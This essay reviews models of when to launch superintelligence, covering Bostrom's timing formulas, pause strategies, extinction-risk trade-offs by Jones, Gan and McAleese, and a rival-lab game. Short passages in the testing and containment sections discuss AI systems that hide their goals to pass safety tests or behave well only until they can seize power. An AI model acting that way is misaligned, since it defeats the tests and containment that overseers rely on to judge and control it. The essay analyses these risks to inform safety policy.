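The 97.1% limit is so high because 1,400 is 35 times 40. It means only that someone who wants to maximise expected years of life would do better to launch at a 97% risk than never to launch. It would still be foolish to launch at that risk if a few years of safety research could reduce it to 20%.

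### When to launch

The next model therefore includes the option to delay the launch. Let m0 = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before launch and m1 = 1/1,400 the rate after it, and let P fall at a rate k as safety research advances. Bostrom gives formulas for expected years of life and for the best launch date, but skips the algebra between them. One can reconstruct it by comparing what the average person gains and loses by waiting one more year.

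They gain the extra year itself. They also gain from the lower risk, since P falls by about kP and a successful launch is worth 1/m1 years, which makes kP/m1. On the other side, they have a chance m0 of dying during the year and missing a launch that is worth (1 − P)/m1 years on average. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains and losses are equal:

1 + kP/m1 = m0(1 − P)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms with P gives the rule:

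launch when P has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k).

If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, k is 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall to the threshold from 50% and 8.1 months from 20%, which matches the waits Bostrom reports. At a risk of 50%, waiting one more year gains about 75 years of expected life and loses about 18, so waiting is clearly better. At 5%, it gains about 8 years and loses about 33, so under the model, launching immediately is better.

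Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. With no progress, k is zero and the threshold returns to 97.1%, because waiting doesn't reduce the risk. With progress of 90% a year and a starting risk of 50%, the optimal wait is only 1.7 years, because researchers finish most of the work quickly. The longest waits come when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for. With progress of 10% a year, the chance of killing everyone is still almost one in five at the optimal launch date.

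The model probably overstates the harm of waiting, however. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million, or less than 0.8% of the population. Forty years is a fair average for how long people have left, but most will die towards the end of that time, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model assumes. The later models use the same constant rate. If we use 0.8% instead of 2.5%, the threshold at 10% progress falls from 18.6% to 6.4%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to almost eleven years. Launching eventually would still be better than never launching, but the argument for hurrying is much weaker than the published waits suggest.

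### What changes the answer

People often care less about benefits the further away they are. Bostrom models this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch count as about 33 years, and the 40 years without a launch count as about 18. With no safety progress, the highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 18/33, or about 44%. At a starting risk of 50%, discounting changes the answer from "launch" to "never".

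If life after launch is twice as good, the 33 discounted years count as 65 and the limit rises to about 72%, so the answer at a 50% risk changes back to "launch". This effect has a ceiling when safety research is making progress. At 10% progress and a 3% discount rate, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above 34%, even if life after launch would be infinitely good, because waiting still raises the chance of reaching it.

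A large enough improvement in quality of life also reverses the effect of discounting. With a starting risk of 50%, 10% progress and no improvement in quality, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life afterwards is twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people don't want to put off the better life.

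Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, yet a model that just adds up expected years gives flipping and declining the same value. He therefore values each additional year a little less than the last, using estimates from health economics. Under his middle setting, doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin flip is worth about 84% of the life one already has and people should refuse it. A lifespan 35 times as long is about 14 times as valuable, which by itself would lower the go/no-go limit from 97.1% to about 93%.

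The post version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits from a starting risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | With a 3% discount rate | Also with life twice as good | Also with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
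| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

If safety research moves quickly, people with quite different preferences should wait for similar lengths of time, but if it moves slowly, how long to wait depends heavily on preferences that nobody has measured for a choice like this one. The rate of progress is also a guess, because nobody can yet measure launch risk, let alone how much of it researchers remove in a year.

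### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who can expect only five more years has a yearly death rate of about 20%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the rule favors launching for that person once the risk is below about 65%. For someone who expects another 60 years, the threshold is about 13%. If the risk is now 50%, the first person should want a launch today, and the second should want to wait more than twelve years.

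Bostrom argues that people whose lives are going badly should also accept more risk, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Many moral theories give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, an approach called prioritarianism. He concludes that such a theory would favour an earlier launch than the basic models do. He also argues that the younger populations of poor countries are not a reason to wait longer, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

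The conclusion prioritarians reach could depend on who they count as worse off. Old people have fewer years left but have already lived more. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the younger one has the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far, so he prefers to compare people's total lifespans. In rich countries this tends to favour an earlier launch, because the young will probably benefit from decades of medical progress, which leaves people now around 80 with the lowest total life expectancy.

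The result is different if a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Then the old have little at stake and a launch mainly endangers the young, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but we can't infer from it how much they would value a thousand more years, or what risk to their grandchildren they would accept to get them.

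Bostrom writes that an old person may prefer a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while a young person may prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents. He expects the two preferences to roughly cancel out. They might do so among people already alive, but a failed launch could take sixty years of life from a grandchild, while a delay could take five ordinary years from a grandparent. These losses are comparable only if we count the centuries that the grandparent might gain from a successful launch.

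### Reaching capability fast, then pausing

In the models so far, somebody could launch a superintelligence at any time, and safety improves steadily. Bostrom then splits the process into two phases. Developers first work towards a system capable enough to launch, and once they have it, they choose how long to pause before deploying it at scale.

He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and develop methods they hope will carry over. Afterwards they can run the real system under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and use it to speed up their research. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would then slow. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

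Suppose the system is available today and the risk is 50%. The first burst of work would bring the risk down to about 35%, and the following year to about 26%. Five more years, each cutting the remaining risk by 5%, would bring it only to about 20%. With discounting and risk aversion at their middle settings, the best choice is to pause for 1.3 years and launch when the risk is 26%. If the risk starts at 5%, the best pause is 3.6 months, and if it starts at 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years.

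These pauses end exactly when the assumed progress slows down, at 0.3 years (3.6 months), 1.3 years (one year later) and 6.3 years (five years after that). The same durations recur in the other scenarios. The advice to pause briefly therefore comes largely from the assumption that the rapid gains will be brief. Bostrom gives a plausible argument for this assumption but no measurements.

If developers can also shorten the first phase, they often should. In one scenario, capability is five years away, safety improves by 10% a year in the meantime, and the risk today is 20%. The best plan is then to reach capability immediately and launch after a pause of 1.3 years, 3.7 years before capability would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the model, the only drawback of rushing is losing the safety research that people would have done in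 the skipped years. A real rush might also make developers careless or bring more competitors into the race.

The plan also depends on keeping the system contained while people study it and use it for research. MIRI's argument from the previous section casts doubt on this, since a system that behaves well while it cannot seize power might not behave well once it can. Anthropic's use of unreleased models does too, because a system that helps build its successor inside the laboratory is in effect already deployed. If the dangerous moment comes before the planned pause, people will have hurried through the first phase without getting the safety gains that were supposed to justify it.

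The best length for a pause also depends on the background death rate during it. If nearly superhuman AI made the world more dangerous and doubled that rate, the best pause would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6, assuming a starting risk of 80% and a system available today. If medicine instead cut the rate to 1 in 1,400 without a launch, the best pause would be 18 years, or almost 34 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom thinks a sudden worsening is more likely than a sudden improvement, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take time to spread around the world.

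### Testing before launch

A developer would normally adjust its launch date as it learned more. In the most elaborate model, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows the true risk when the system first exists, and that seven values are equally likely: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with risk r fails the test with probability r.

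The seven values average 50%, so the estimate is 40% by the time of the first test. It falls to about 24% if the system passes and rises to about 64% if it fails. The developer updates the estimate after every test and launches once waiting is no longer worthwhile. The launch therefore comes early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing.

In all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, testing raises expected value by between 0.06% and 3.6% compared with a fixed pause. In one, it lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it allows a launch about two years earlier at a slightly higher risk. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the crude, infrequent tests he assumes, and says tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

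Tests also have to remain informative when the system is intelligent enough to recognise them. In the model, a system with a risk of 95% fails 95% of the time. A real system that was hiding its goals might pass every time, and each pass would wrongly lower the estimated risk. In a different context, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence might conceal both its goals and its intelligence, and says there is growing evidence that current systems are starting to have the awareness this would require.

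### How a pause can go wrong

Nobody can choose a perfectly timed pause, and Bostrom lists many ways a badly designed one could do harm. If it came too early and seemed to achieve nothing, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Regulators could add paperwork without reducing the real danger. Development could move to less cooperative countries, or to the military if the rules exempt national security. If chips and algorithms kept improving while developers stopped building larger systems, progress after the pause could be sudden, leaving people no chance to get used to weaker systems first. A pause intended to be temporary might also become permanent.

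He compares the last danger to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to do it in a minute. Officials could keep postponing a launch in the same way, or each new group of leaders might be young and healthy enough to prefer a further delay. As long as safety research is working, endless delay would come from people ignoring the model's rule. The threshold stays at 18.6% while the risk falls towards it, so the recommended wait gets shorter each year. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mistakenly thinks the model itself leads to endless delay, because people who ran it again every year would always get the same recommendation to wait.

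The danger also depends on who pauses. Bostrom most favours a pause in which a leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he notes that the leaders are at most a few months apart. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more of the dangers on his list. An international ban with inspections could prevent development from moving elsewhere, but it is the most likely to become permanent because the work could not continue anywhere. He sees some promise in a limited agreement in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

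Another commenter objects that most of the list describes pauses that fail, whereas a successful pause would also stop work on algorithms and would end when people agreed that it was safe to go on. The objection is fair, but Bostrom's point is that people who campaign for a good pause may get a bad one. A race to capability should get the same scrutiny, though. Bostrom lists the ways a pause could go wrong in far more detail than the ways a race could, and his own strategy relies on somebody being able to stop at the end of that race.

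### Are years of life the right thing to count?

Häggström admires much of Bostrom's earlier work but calls this paper's position abhorrent. He objects that it counts only people alive today, and that it measures their well-being when it should respect their preferences. He suggests that if you asked an average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, they would think you were mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He also faults Bostrom for leaving out consent.

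Bostrom could reply that people's first reactions are unreliable, and that many people accept risky surgery. Häggström anticipates this reply and calls it paternalism. He doesn't always oppose paternalism, but he rejects it when it involves a 95% chance of killing everyone. He has a point about the evidence, because the model's risk aversion comes from studies of ordinary health choices, where a bad result means that one person dies earlier. Those studies can't show how people would feel about a gamble with the lives of everyone they know.

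Many commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* make similar complaints. One says that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in gambling everything on a tiny chance of immortality. The go/no-go model does not go quite that far, since it requires about a 3% chance of success, and earlier attempts at immortality, such as alchemy, had lower odds. Others argue that the calculation leaves out people's wishes for their children to live happily and for humanity to continue. Bostrom agrees that people have these wishes, but he describes the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated morality, worth studying separately before anyone tries to combine the parts. He also thinks that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live.

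That defence is reasonable for a philosophy paper, and Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. But some of his conclusions leave out the condition they depend on. He calls surgery the appropriate analogy, without adding "if only people now alive matter". In the PDF, it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the online post this is "plausible", which fits his results better. Häggström writes that the thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. One commenter expects people to repeat the surgery metaphor and "swift to harbor" without the conditions, and Bostrom concedes that this is plausible.

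One commenter tested how much the answer depends on pure self-interest. They rebuilt Bostrom's basic timing model, correcting a misprint in one of the published waits, and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% yearly progress, a purely selfish person would wait eight months and expect 1,120 more years of life. Someone willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and expect 1,008. The longer wait would cut the extinction risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%, so even in Bostrom's model a fairly small personal sacrifice removes two-thirds of the remaining risk. This makes the result fragile, because most people care at least a little about what happens after their death.

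Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows P to mean the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, more than 40, so this launch too would pass the go/no-go test. The commenter who noticed this thinks almost everyone would find such a launch horrible. They add that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse for anyone who cares about humanity's survival, because the first launch leaves survivors.

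Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not whether the risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness, which matters to people who dislike very unequal outcomes. He adds that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. His first reply is correct, so the 97.1% limit can't justify a launch by itself. The second is less convincing, because in his own model somebody launches the superintelligence rather than just allowing technology to progress.

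### Doubts about the promised benefits

Several commenters call the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and one says that with a million or a billion years instead, an immediate launch would be the model's optimal choice in nearly every case. Bostrom agrees that he chose the figure somewhat arbitrarily, but denies that it drives the results of the fuller models. Applying the rule shows that he is right. If people never died after a successful launch, m1 would be zero, and at 10% yearly progress the threshold would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the wait would fall from 9.4 years to 9.1.

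If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same rule would give a threshold of 6.4% and a wait of 19.5 years. The result therefore depends little on whether people would live for 1,400 years or forever, and much more on whether superintelligence would largely defeat ageing. Bostrom's evidence that it would is mostly the general expectation that a vastly more intelligent system would be vastly better at medicine. If a system that spared humanity had only a 1% chance of delivering the long lives, and otherwise left lifespans as they are, the go/no-go limit would fall from 97.1% to about 25%.

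The treatments would also have to reach people. A commenter points out that in every model everyone gets the longer life, when it might go only to billionaires. If 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, the world's average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 1 in 78,000. This is an extreme case, since treatments often get cheaper and a superintelligence could make them cheaper still. Bostrom treats the question of who benefits as outside the scope of his paper, but the argument that the poor should want an earlier launch assumes they would share in the gains.

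Some outcomes could be worse than death. One commenter worries about a system that obeys a few powerful people and lets them rule everyone else permanently. Another replies that nobody would need servants once machines did everything better, and the first answers that people also enjoy dominating others. In Bostrom's models, a failed launch has a value of zero, and no outcome is worse. If every failure instead meant 1,400 years of life as bad as a successful launch would be good, the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97.1% to 48.6%.

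Finally, there may be other ways to save the same lives. One commenter objects that Bostrom treats life extension without superintelligence as a variation on his main model and never estimates how likely it is. Another notes that his argument supports cryonics just as well. Cryonics means freezing bodies in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and it would not put anyone else at risk. Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would make a later launch better for people now alive. But he points out that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow, although AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

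## Weighing the risk when future generations count

On the person-affecting view, people lose the years they had left if a launch fails, and the centuries they might have gained if the launch is refused. The impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future. Waiting then looks much less harmful and a failed launch much worse, because extinction prevents later generations from being born, while the 170,000 deaths a day that make waiting so harmful in Bostrom's 2026 models do not.

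### Speed against safety

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He pointed out that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses lives that would have been worth living. He concluded that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should maximise the chance that humanity settles the universe at all, rather than develop technology as fast as possible.

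Suppose good lives could continue for a billion years. A year's delay would lose one billionth of that future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save one hundredth of it on average. The cut in risk would therefore be worth a delay of up to ten million years. If the future lasted only a million years, the same cut would still be worth a delay of up to ten thousand years.

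The argument has little force for someone who thinks that failing to create a happy person harms nobody. Bostrom held that even utilitarians who count only existing people should accept a modified version of his conclusion, but his 2026 models show how much that conclusion can change. He had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside, and he says he may never do it.

### How long to wait

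Even if a year's delay costs almost nothing in itself, people can wait too long, because something else may destroy humanity first. Binder modelled this trade-off in 2021, and the economist Li Gan later built on the same condition (Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). Let h be the yearly background risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's future, T the number of years people wait, and P(T) the launch risk after that wait. The aim is to maximise the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch:

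exp(−hT) × (1 − P(T)).

If safety research reduces P at a rate k, one more year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by about kP. It also costs about h(1 − P), because a catastrophe during the wait destroys a good future only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting stops being worthwhile when kP = h(1 − P), so the rule is:

launch when P has fallen to h/(h + k).

This is close to the rule for people now alive, which uses an average person's yearly chance of dying, which Bostrom set at 2.5%, in place of h. The chance that everyone dies in a given year is presumably much smaller, so the impersonal rule requires a much safer launch.

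These figures follow from the rule and are not estimates from any paper. Suppose launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, so that k is 0.105. If h is 0.1% a year, people should launch after 29 years, when the risk reaches about 0.9%. Their chance of surviving both dangers is then about 96%, compared with 80% if they launch immediately. If h is 1% a year, they should launch after 8 years, when the risk reaches about 8.7%, and their chance of surviving both dangers is about 84%.

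Misjudging h in either direction lowers the chance of survival. If people wait 29 years because they think h is 0.1% and it is really 1%, their chance of survival falls to about 74%, which is worse than launching at once. If they make the opposite mistake and launch after 8 years, their chance is 91% instead of 96%.

The rate of safety progress matters just as much. With h at 0.1%, the best wait is 79 years if research cuts the risk by 1% a year, and 7 years if it cuts the risk by 50% a year. With no progress, the threshold is 100%, because a constant background risk will eventually destroy humanity and any chance of escape is better than none. This result assumes that only superintelligence could remove the background risk. Arms control or better defences against pandemics might also reduce it, which would make the argument for launching a system that never gets safer much weaker.

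The model also treats every successful launch as equally good and leaves out outcomes worse than extinction.

### What sets the two rates

Nobody has measured h or k, but McAleese (2022) made rough guesses at both in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. He guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. At that rate, researchers would need about fifty years to eliminate the risk.

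Researchers will probably solve the easiest problems first, which would slow progress later. But more people may join the field, and their work should become more relevant as it becomes clearer what kind of AI they need to make safe. McAleese guesses that these effects combine to make progress roughly linear. He calls his figures very uncertain, and they date from when GPT-3 was his example of a capable system.

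McAleese divides the background risk into state risks, which build up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, and step risks, which come with a single event such as the arrival of a new technology. He takes his numbers from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war and climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers combined. McAleese adds up the state risks and gets about 0.003% a year, about 300 times less than the one percentage point a year he expects from alignment research. If these were the only other dangers, he thinks we could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without much accumulated risk.

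Future technologies are a much bigger worry. Ord gave engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and McAleese gets a total of about 8% when he includes other human-made dangers. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is a little over 0.08% a year, close to the 0.1% in the first example above. But the risk probably won't be the same every year. If a technology that lets almost anyone make a deadly virus is ten years away, h may be low for ten years and then jump.

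This gives people a reason to build superintelligence first, since it could protect them from the virus. Otherwise they would have to survive the virus and then the launch. McAleese objects that hurrying leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel out the benefit. He prefers to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, although he admits this would take a lot of coordination.

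He would favour speeding up AI if a year's delay added more than about 1% to the other risks. But on his own numbers, those risks would have to exceed 2% a year to outweigh a one-point gain in safety, because a launch with a 50% risk would rescue humanity only half the time. His estimates of the other risks are far below 2%, so they support waiting until alignment research stops making progress.

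Delay can also raise the launch risk. As computers get cheaper, more groups can afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety team. McAleese thinks this hardware overhang would be harmful on balance, and that a war between major powers would make cooperation harder.

### Growth, longer lives and extinction

So far, survival has been the only thing at stake. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, also considers what people would gain if they survived, and asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth. In the 2023 working paper, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it brings some chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

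yearly risk × value of a year of life < growth rate,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. For an average American this value is about six, because US estimates put a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. With a yearly risk of 1%, the left side is 6%, so society should start using the AI. With a risk of 2% it is 12%, and society should shut the AI down immediately.

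People become less willing to gamble as they get richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar does less for them. How quickly this happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If the AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should then use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, extra consumption loses value faster and well-being has a ceiling, so society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

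Jones then considers a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting if the alternative is normal growth of 2% a year. "Longer lives" means that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
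|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly raises the limit, because people who are already comfortable have nearly all the well-being that consumption can provide. Longer lives raise the limit a great deal. A cure saves years of life and extinction destroys them, so the diminishing benefit of consumption doesn't reduce the value of the cure.

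These calculations already include future people, but they give later well-being less weight. If later well-being gets almost full weight and AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, in line with *Astronomical Waste*. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even when γ is 3. Jones explains this result with a simpler case. Suppose the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live. The population eventually doubles, so someone who wants to maximise total well-being would accept a 50% risk of extinction.

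This doesn't justify a hurried launch, because the comparison is between adopting the AI now and never adopting it. If people could adopt it thirty years later at a much lower risk, nearly all future generations would still get the longer lives. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be reduced any further. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, some pause is best under certain settings.

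Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. An individual's risk of dying is the same in both cases, but on the impersonal view the chance of extinction is far worse, because when 10% die, the survivors can still have descendants.

### Paying to reduce the risk

People can also spend money to make a launch safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop the AI anyway and asks how much reducing the risk would be worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than yearly US output per person, which is about $85,000.

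In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If society counts only people now alive, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises the best share to 29.5%.

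Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. When only present people counted, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. Zero is best when the risk is small or when money does little to reduce it. For example, it would be best to spend nothing if spending could remove at most a tenth of the baseline risk instead of half. Jones has no measurement of how well the spending works, so the exact shares deserve little confidence. Still, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in about two-thirds of the runs, even without counting future generations.

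### When to pause in order to learn

In Binder's model, the danger of waiting comes from sources other than AI. Gan adds the danger from AI systems already running. His scenario starts with a system that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Gan takes both figures from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates.

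For a short pause, the value of one more month is

safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of standing still.

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance means H is 1.386. At the start, a month of safety research at the usual level cuts all later danger by about 8%, while the existing system adds only 0.002 to H, so pausing for that month lowers H by about 0.117. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at this point would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40%. If the lab also moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research during the pause, the chance falls to 15%.

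Later months are worth less, and by about month 16 a pause with the usual amount of safety research makes things worse, because the systems already running are dangerous and new knowledge would prevent little further danger.

This complicates Bostrom's advice to reach capability quickly and then pause. That advice relies on safety research being more productive when the system is more advanced. Gan tests a case in which productivity triples over the 18 months, and an immediate pause is still best. A later pause is clearly better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless. The best pause then starts after about nine months and leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause, which is a small improvement given how much more powerful the systems become in the meantime.

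Regulators may want to promise limits on both monthly risk and delay. In Gan's scenario, the combined hazard from three companies must stay below about 5% a month, and no milestone may arrive more than a year late. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both limits. If it is at least 69% as productive, the lab can meet them by using all its computing power for safety research for a year, then following the original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

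At the 69% level, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan doesn't know whether some other policy would work between 57% and 69%. Slowing down can also do harm if safety research achieves nothing. A rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power and gives 25% to safety then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems operate for longer before development is complete.

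### Keeping both options open

If people wait, they can still launch later, but they can't undo a launch that goes wrong. This seems like a reason to wait even when launching looks slightly better on average. Jones cites a more general version of this argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology if some of its harms are irreversible.

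The option to launch later is valuable only if people might learn something that changes their decision, or can make the launch safer in the meantime. Suppose a successful launch is worth 1, extinction 0 and permanent refusal 0.5. The launch risk is equally likely to be 2% or 80%, and ten years of research will reveal which. Launching now is worth 0.59 on average. Waiting carries a 1% chance of some other catastrophe during the decade, but it lets people launch if the risk is 2% and refuse if it is 80%, which raises the average to 0.73.

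Now suppose the higher possible risk is 40%. Launching would still be worth 0.6, more than refusing, so people would launch whatever the research found. If the research only measured the risk without reducing it, waiting would have gained them nothing. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to delay mainly when there is a plan for learning during the delay.

A long refusal to build superintelligence may also become irreversible. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* lists permanently giving up superintelligence's benefits among the dangers Bostrom describes in a pause. On the impersonal view, this loss would be larger than the loss to people now alive, because every later generation would go without those benefits too.

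We can add this danger to the launch rule. Suppose each year of delay has a 0.5% chance of making refusal permanent, and that permanent refusal would be as bad as extinction. With h at 0.1%, the total yearly danger becomes 0.6%, and the best wait in the earlier example falls from 29 years to about 12. If permanent refusal would lose only half of the future's value, the best wait is about 18 years. The danger of never launching can shorten the wait a lot, but even these pessimistic assumptions don't support launching now at a 20% risk.

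They are probably pessimistic. A later government can repeal a ban, whereas extinction is permanent. People who live under a ban can also still have children, cure diseases and perhaps settle other planets with weaker technology. A permanent refusal would be more worrying if people without superintelligence were bound to die out eventually from some other cause, because they would have given up their best protection.

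### If AI successors have value

A superintelligence that killed us might then build its own civilisation. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom locates the value of the future in sentient beings living worthwhile lives, and such beings need not be human. On this view, a takeover by conscious, happy AI systems would destroy less value than a nuclear war that left no survivors.

Let s be the share of a good future's value that an AI civilisation would preserve, averaged over all the ways a launch could fail. The loss from failure shrinks to 1 − s of what it was, and the rule becomes:

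launch when P has fallen to h/(h + k), divided by (1 − s).

If s is a half, the acceptable risk doubles. In the earlier example with h at 0.1%, people should launch at a risk of 1.9%, after 22 years instead of 29. With h at 1%, they should launch at a risk of about 17%, after 16 months instead of 8 years. A belief about the inner lives of future machines can therefore matter as much as the two unknown rates.

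Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect such a future to be empty, would put s near zero. s could be negative if the system created minds that suffered. If the suffering were as bad as a successful launch would be good, s would be −1 and, with h at 0.1%, the best wait would grow to almost 36 years.

A high value of s does not by itself justify launching now. If AI successors would preserve 90% of the future's value and h is 0.1%, the best wait is still about seven years, because a long future makes the remaining 10% worth protecting. People alive today could also object that a failed launch would kill them all, however well the successors lived.

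## Why rivals may build it against their own judgement

The launch rules in the last two sections assume that one decision-maker chooses for everyone. In practice, several companies and at least two governments could launch, and each has to guess what the others will do. A company might launch even though it thinks nobody should, because it expects a rival to go ahead anyway.

At the FAR.AI event in October, some people called this situation a Prisoner's Dilemma. In such a game, each player gains by choosing selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had done so. Others disagreed. Conitzer worked out a small game to check, and found that whether the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how large the danger is and whether a second launch adds to it.

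### A game for two companies

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a company a benefit of 1, and each start does expected damage r to both companies. Neither gains anything from the other's start. If the damages add up, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2, −1/2 | −2, −2 |
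| Only A starts | 3/4, −1/4 | 1/4, −3/4 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| Only B starts | −1/4, 3/4 | −3/4, 1/4 | −3/2, −1/2 |
| Neither starts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Starting changes a company's payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other company does, so each company does better by starting as long as r is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r. When r is above 1/2, this is less than the 0 each would get if neither started.

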